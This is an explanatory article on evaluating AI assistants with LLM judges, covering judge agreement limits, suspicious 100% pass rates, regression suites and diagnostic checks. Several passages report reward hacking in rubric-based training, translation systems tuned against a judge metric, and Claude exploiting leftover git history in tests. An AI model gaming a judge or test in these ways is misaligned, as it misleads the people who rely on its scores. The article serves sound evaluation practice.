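Real judges usually save less. On MMLU, an older multiple-choice test, and on MT-bench, the researchers found a factor above 2 only when leading 2024 models graded the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Treating MMLU's 57 subjects separately didn't change much. When Claude graded GPT-4, the factor exceeded 2 in 6 of them. Letting the judge give a probability instead of a verdict improved the estimates somewhat, but a version of the same limit still applies.

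A high agreement rate doesn't guarantee that a judge will reduce the number of human labels needed. The shop's judge would agree with people on 84% of the new version's replies, more than the true pass rate of 80%, so the limit of 2 doesn't apply. But its verdicts correlate only weakly with the human labels ($\rho^2 = 0.19$), so each label used with the judge is worth at most 1.23 labels without it.

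Kim and colleagues found that using one model's answers as the key gives stronger models too little credit. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt prove that doing so can completely reverse a ranking. On questions with two possible answers, this happens if every graded model gets right every question the judge gets right, plus some others.

A team can still save more labels in two ways. It can reuse labels from earlier models with Rogan–Gladen, which the proof doesn't cover, but this relies on the judge's error rates staying constant, and the team can check that only with new labels. It can also make grading easier than the task itself. If adding the returns policy and the order record to the prompt raised the shop's TNR from 40% to 90%, the judge would agree with people on 94% of replies. With unlimited judge verdicts, 200 labels would then be worth about 610.

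## What a 100% pass rate tells you

Suppose the shop's engineers test another version of the assistant and the judge passes every reply. Husain and Shankar wrote in July 2025 that a team with this result probably isn't challenging its system enough, and that a 70% pass rate might come from a more meaningful test. *AI Evals*, the current web edition of their guide, describes teams whose tests pass while users still run into problems. Anthropic wrote in January 2026 that a test at 100% can still show that something has broken, but can't show further improvement.

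Anthropic's point holds for every perfect score, because nothing can score higher. Husain and Shankar's claim is about the usual cause, so it can be wrong in a particular case, and they describe their guide as opinions about what works most of the time. They don't derive the 70% figure, and it is hard to see how they could. Verdicts vary most at a pass rate of 50%, not 70%, and the right target also depends on the judge. If the shop's judge reported 70%, the corrected rate would be $(0.70 + 0.40 - 1)/0.35$, or 29%, so an engineer who aimed for 70% with this judge would be aiming for an assistant that gets about seven in ten replies wrong.

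The meaning of a pass rate also depends on where the test cases came from. On a random sample of customers' questions, the pass rate estimates how often customers get a good reply, and the shop should want it to be as high as possible. If engineers picked the cases for their difficulty, the rate depends mostly on which cases they chose. The advice about 70% makes sense only for these hand-picked cases, where a fair number of failures gives the engineers something to fix.

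### Five explanations

| Explanation | Sign | What would rule it out |
|---|---|---|
| Easy cases | A much weaker assistant also passes, and people think its replies are good | The weaker assistant fails often |
| Criteria that do not discriminate | People prefer some replies to others, but all of them satisfy the rubric even when a person applies it | The weaker assistant fails often |
| A lenient judge | People applying the same rubric fail replies that the judge passed | The judge fails replies known to be bad |
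| A system tuned against this judge | The judge's scores have risen with each version, but people's ratings haven't | People who haven't seen the verdicts rate the new replies as highly as the judge does |
| Real mastery | People pass the replies, and the judge fails bad ones | A bad reply turns up among the passes |

Several of these can be true at once. Cases can be easy because they all have the same correct answer. If every test question concerned a return that the shop accepts, an assistant that always said yes would pass them all. To avoid this problem when testing web search in its Claude app, Anthropic included both questions that called for a search and questions that Claude should answer from what it already knew.

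Even criteria that once had a high discrimination index become less informative as a system improves. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) argues that when a rubric supplies the reward in training, it matters most that the rubric scores the best responses correctly.

Leniency alone rarely produces a perfect score on a large test. The shop's judge is very lenient, but it still failed 31 of the original 200 replies.

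### Tuning against the judge

A team tunes a system against a judge whenever it uses the judge's scores to choose between versions. Suppose the engineers write 15 versions of the assistant's instructions and keep the highest-scoring one on 200 replies. Even if all 15 were equally good, the judge's random variation (1.6 points, as calculated earlier) would put the winner about 3 points above the average. That gain disappears when the engineers run the judge again, but any gain from the judge's consistent errors remains, and only people or a better judge can detect it.

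Reinforcement learning applies the same selection much more strongly. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on medical and science questions with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. A panel of three models not used in the training, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, graded the same responses by the same rubrics. GPT-4o-mini's scores rose sharply, while the panel's rose much less and levelled off.

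The researchers also measured how often all three panel members rejected a criterion that GPT-4o-mini had just begun to credit. On medical questions, this rate rose from 39% early in training to 65% at the end, and on science questions it rose from 63% to 75%. With GPT-OSS-120B, a more accurate training judge, the rate didn't grow and stayed between 15% and 28%.

A better judge solved only part of the problem. With the rubric, the panel preferred the medical model trained with GPT-OSS-120B to the original model on 85.8% of prompts, but without it, the panel preferred the original on 78.4%. It found the trained model's responses more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. Part of the fault lay in what the rubric left out, so a second judge using the same rubric would have confirmed the apparent improvement.

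Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, found a similar split. They trained Qwen3-8B with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and every 20 steps they had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade the model's responses to questions outside the training set. On a hard medical benchmark, GPT-4o-mini's score climbed to 72%. Claude's score peaked at 31.2% after about 240 steps and then fell, averaging 28.2% over the last 200 of the 600 steps. On the training questions, GPT-4o-mini's score for the same model averaged 98% over those last 200 steps.

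As Yang and colleagues acknowledge, Claude may just be a harsher judge, so the size of the gap means little. But a constant difference in severity can't make one score fall while the other rises. They reduced the problem, but didn't eliminate it, by leaving a random part of the rubric out of the reward at each step. On science questions, the fall from the peak shrank from 21.5 points to 16.4 when they left out about half of the criteria.

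Both studies come mainly from Scale AI. They use GPT-4o-mini, a 2024 model, as the weak judge and measure quality with other models instead of people. Mahmoud and colleagues did check their panel against medical and science experts, and the panel agreed with the experts about as well as experts agree with each other in published benchmarks.

*Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) evaluated 60 machine translation systems. For most languages, the automatic ranking combined five measures, two of them versions of an LLM judge called GEMBA-ESA. The system Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in the automatic ranking for all but one language pair, but human evaluators rated it considerably below the best systems. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) had already warned that some systems had been optimised for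 the measures in use, and *Findings* reports that some participants had used GEMBA-ESA as a reward. Tuning is therefore a plausible cause of Shy-hunyuan-MT's lower human ratings, but the rankings alone can't prove it, since automatic measures can overrate a system for other reasons.

Tuning can also make a system worse from the start. Kumar and colleagues had a system revise its answers using feedback from a judge that hadn't seen the material the answers had to follow. The revised answers were worse than the originals on both instruction following and question answering, and on instruction following they got worse with every round.

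### Twenty passes out of 20

Suppose the engineers try the new version on 20 questions and the judge passes all 20. If the judge fails a share $f$ of replies in the long run, the chance of a clean sweep is $(1-f)^{20}$. This falls to 5% at

$$f = 1 - 0.05^{1/20} = 0.139$$

so the judge's long-run rate of fail verdicts could be as high as 13.9%. To turn that into a rate of bad replies, call the true failure rate $q$. The judge fails 5% of good replies and 40% of bad ones, which gives

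$$f = 0.05\,(1-q) + 0.40\,q = 0.05 + 0.35\,q$$

and at $f = 0.139$, $q$ is 0.25. After 20 passes out of 20, a quarter of the assistant's replies could still be bad. The old version, with 30% bad replies, would get a clean sweep about 3% of the time, and a flawless assistant would get one only 36% of the time, because the judge would usually fail at least one good reply.

### Two hundred passes out of 200

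A larger clean sweep ought to be better news. But if all 200 replies were good, the chance that the judge would fail none of them is

$$0.95^{200} = 0.000035$$

or 3.5 in 100,000. Bad replies would only make a clean sweep less likely, since the judge fails those more often. The correction formula gives an equally impossible answer, a true pass rate of 114%.

The TPR of 95% is an estimate from 140 good replies, of which the judge failed 7. A fairer calculation pools those 140 with the 200 new ones. If the judge hadn't changed and all the new replies were good, the 7 false failures would be equally likely to fall anywhere among the 340. The chance of all 7 falling among the first 140 is about 1 in 550. That is less extreme than 3.5 in 100,000, but passing all 200 new replies still contradicts the judge's calibration.

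The engineers should therefore first check whether the test has changed. Somebody may have edited the judge's prompt, the judge's provider may have updated the model, or the software may be recording unreadable verdicts as passes. The established customer-service benchmark TauBench had a similar fault. It used to count empty responses as successes, according to *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, an account by the maintainers of a benchmark for scientific agents.

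The judge could also pass everything without having changed if all 7 false failures came from one kind of question, such as how to start a return, and the new test contains no such questions.

### Finding the cause

The engineers can start by reading about 30 of the passed replies, along with the exact prompts the judge received. One clearly bad reply rules out real mastery. If they find none, they still can't establish mastery, because up to about 10% of the passed replies could be bad. Reading also shows how the system got its results. In some internal tests, Anthropic found that Claude had gained an unfair advantage by reading the git history (the record of code changes) left over from earlier attempts.

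The next step is to run a clearly weaker system on the same questions. The shop could use a small, old model, or the current assistant with the returns policy deleted from its instructions. Suppose the weaker system gets only 40% of replies right. Even the shop's lenient judge would then pass only about 74%, failing 13 replies in 50. In that case, easy questions and useless criteria can't fully explain the original 100% pass rate. If the weaker system also passes everything, somebody has to read its replies. The questions are too easy if the replies are good, and the criteria or the judge is at fault if they are bad.

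The engineers then test the judge directly by mixing 30 planted failures, preferably real mistakes from earlier versions, in with the other replies. If the judge marks 12 of the 30 as failures, its TNR is 40%, with an interval of about 25 to 58% (by Wilson's formula, which is more accurate for small samples than a plain plus-or-minus margin). This is enough to show that the judge is lenient, but not exactly how lenient. If it marks all 30 as failures, its TNR on mistakes of these kinds is probably at least 90%.

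When a planted failure passes, a person should apply the rubric to it. If the person fails the reply, the judge is at fault. If the rubric requires the person to pass it too, the rubric lacks a criterion. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026) measures the same false-pass rate with an "over-crediting probe" and treats it as a sign of how much a judge rewards form over outcome.

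Planted failures can't rule out tuning, because they contain only mistakes that somebody has already noticed. To check for it, support agents have to label a random sample of the passed replies without seeing the verdicts. The engineers should mix in some bad replies so that the agents don't get used to passing everything. If the agents pass all 60 of the randomly sampled replies, at most about 5% of the passed replies are likely to be bad. The agents should also compare some of the new replies with the old version's without using the rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues' panel reversed its preference when the rubric was taken away, and a rubric that no longer suits the assistant could mislead people in the same way.

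If the assistant has passed all these checks, only harder cases can show how far its ability extends. Husain and Shankar suggest writing questions that test the rules in the system's instructions. To vary the questions, they list a few dimensions and combine them. For a support assistant, these might be the type of issue, the customer's mood and what has happened before. At the shop, one combination might be an angry customer asking for the second time about sale shoes that arrived 15 days ago.

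Kocmi and colleagues used a model to predict, from the original text alone, how difficult each document would be to translate. They kept the documents with the highest predicted difficulty and removed garbled ones by hand. Human evaluators often scored even the top system for each language below 90 out of 100.

If the engineers build the harder test from cases that the current assistant failed, the next version will do better on it even if it is no better, because some of those failures were bad luck. The engineers can avoid this by choosing cases for their difficulty before running the assistant on them.

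### Harder cases, not a harsher judge

A team can quickly lower a perfect score by telling the judge to be stricter, but the new failures may be false. If the assistant were flawless and the stricter judge failed 30% of good replies, the score would fall to 70%, and the engineers would spend their time fixing replies that had nothing wrong with them.

CORE-Bench shows that a low score can be misleading. In this benchmark, an agent gets the code and data from a scientific paper and has to reproduce particular results. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42%. A researcher at Anthropic then found that the grading program rejected "96.12" because the reference answer was "96.124991…", that some instructions were ambiguous, and that some results were impossible to reproduce exactly. With these faults corrected and a less restrictive scaffold (the software that lets a model act as an agent), the model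 scored 95%.

Anthropic reports the combined effect of the two changes, but the maintainers give a figure for each. The new scaffold alone raised the score from 42% to 78%. The rise from 78% to 95% came from accepting answers to 8 tasks after a manual check and removing a task whose data was no longer online. About two thirds of the improvement therefore came from the scaffold rather than from grading. The scaffold's effect varied by model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 44% to 62%, while Opus 4.1 did almost 10 points worse with the new scaffold, and the maintainers don't know why.

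When CORE-Bench was built, the best agents scored about 20%, and hardly anyone could have noticed the faults in its grading. The faults appeared once agents were good enough to solve tasks in ways the maintainers hadn't expected. The last few failures on a nearly solved test are therefore the ones most worth checking by hand. Rechecking only failures can only raise the score, so some passes should be rechecked too. CORE-Bench's grader was ordinary code, but an LLM judge with a reference answer can reject a valid alternative just as easily.

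A system can even fail a test by doing better than the test's designers expected. On a flight-booking task in another benchmark, Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy that got the customer a better result, and the test marked it as a failure.

A score of 0% should raise the same suspicion. Anthropic advises that when a leading model fails a task in all of many attempts, the task is more often broken than too hard. It recommends writing a reference solution for each task, which is a known good output that passes every check. At the shop, a senior agent could write a reply to any question that the assistant always fails. If the judge fails that reply too, the engineers should fix the question or the criteria before they change the assistant.

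### When 100% is what you want

A regression suite is one of three kinds of test that should have a pass rate at or near 100%. It checks whether a system still does what it did before, so a drop in the pass rate signals that something has broken.

For a safety requirement where any failure is unacceptable, the team has to insist on 100%, but a perfect pass rate is weak evidence unless the sample is large. In the earlier example, an assistant disclosed another customer's address once in 5,000 replies. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below that, the shop would need about 15,000 replies without a failure, assuming the judge catches every disclosure. If the judge's TNR is 40%, the shop would need about 37,000 replies that all pass. The engineers would make much better use of their time by testing the assistant with a few hundred questions meant to provoke a disclosure and using a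 program to search each reply for addresses not on the customer's account.

A test run just after a fix should also pass, because the engineers used those cases to make the fix. Suppose they add the 14-day rule to the assistant's instructions and rerun 25 questions about sale items. The passes are evidence that the fix worked only if the judge failed the old replies to the same questions, because a judge that can't detect the mistake would have passed those too. The engineers should also set aside some other sale-item questions while they work on the fix, and use them afterwards to check that it works beyond the 25.

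### From a capability suite to a regression suite

Anthropic distinguishes regression suites from capability suites, which test what a system can't yet do reliably. A capability suite should begin with a low pass rate. As the system improves, it approaches saturation, where it passes every solvable task. Progress then looks slower than it is, because only the hardest tasks remain and a large gain in ability raises the score by only a point or two. Qodo, which makes code-review software, was at first unimpressed by Opus 4.5 because Qodo's tests used single-step coding problems. The model had improved on longer and more complex tasks, and Qodo had to build a new test to measure that improvement.

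A saturated capability suite can "graduate", in Anthropic's word, to become a regression suite. The same cases then test whether the system still does the task every time, rather than whether it can do it at all. This requires more than one attempt per case, because a single pass can hide unreliability. A system that succeeds on 75% of attempts at a task will succeed three times in a row only 42% of the time ($0.75^3$).

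The shop's engineers would keep the cases, criteria and judge version fixed, run the suite after every change to the assistant, and report its result separately from that of the new, harder suite. Descript, which makes a video-editing agent, also runs separate suites for quality and regressions.

The judge's leniency affects how the engineers should set the alarm. On 100 good replies, the shop's judge fails 5 on average, and it fails 10 or more in about 3% of runs. If the engineers investigated only at 10 or more failures, about 14 of the 100 replies would have to be bad for the average run to reach that number. It is much better for a support agent to read the few failed replies after every run and dismiss the false alarms. Then even 5 bad replies would produce at least one confirmed failure 92% of the time ($1 - 0.6^5$).

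A saturated test has uses besides graduation. The *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard now lists that benchmark as solved, and its maintainers planned to open a second set of papers that they had kept private until then. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) argues against retiring such a benchmark just because accuracy has stopped rising. It uses CORE-Bench to study whether agents take shortcuts, how well their skill transfers to different tasks, how efficient they are and how reliably they succeed. The shop could similarly use its old suite to compare versions that pass every case, since they may still differ a good deal in what they cost per reply or how often customers have to ask again.
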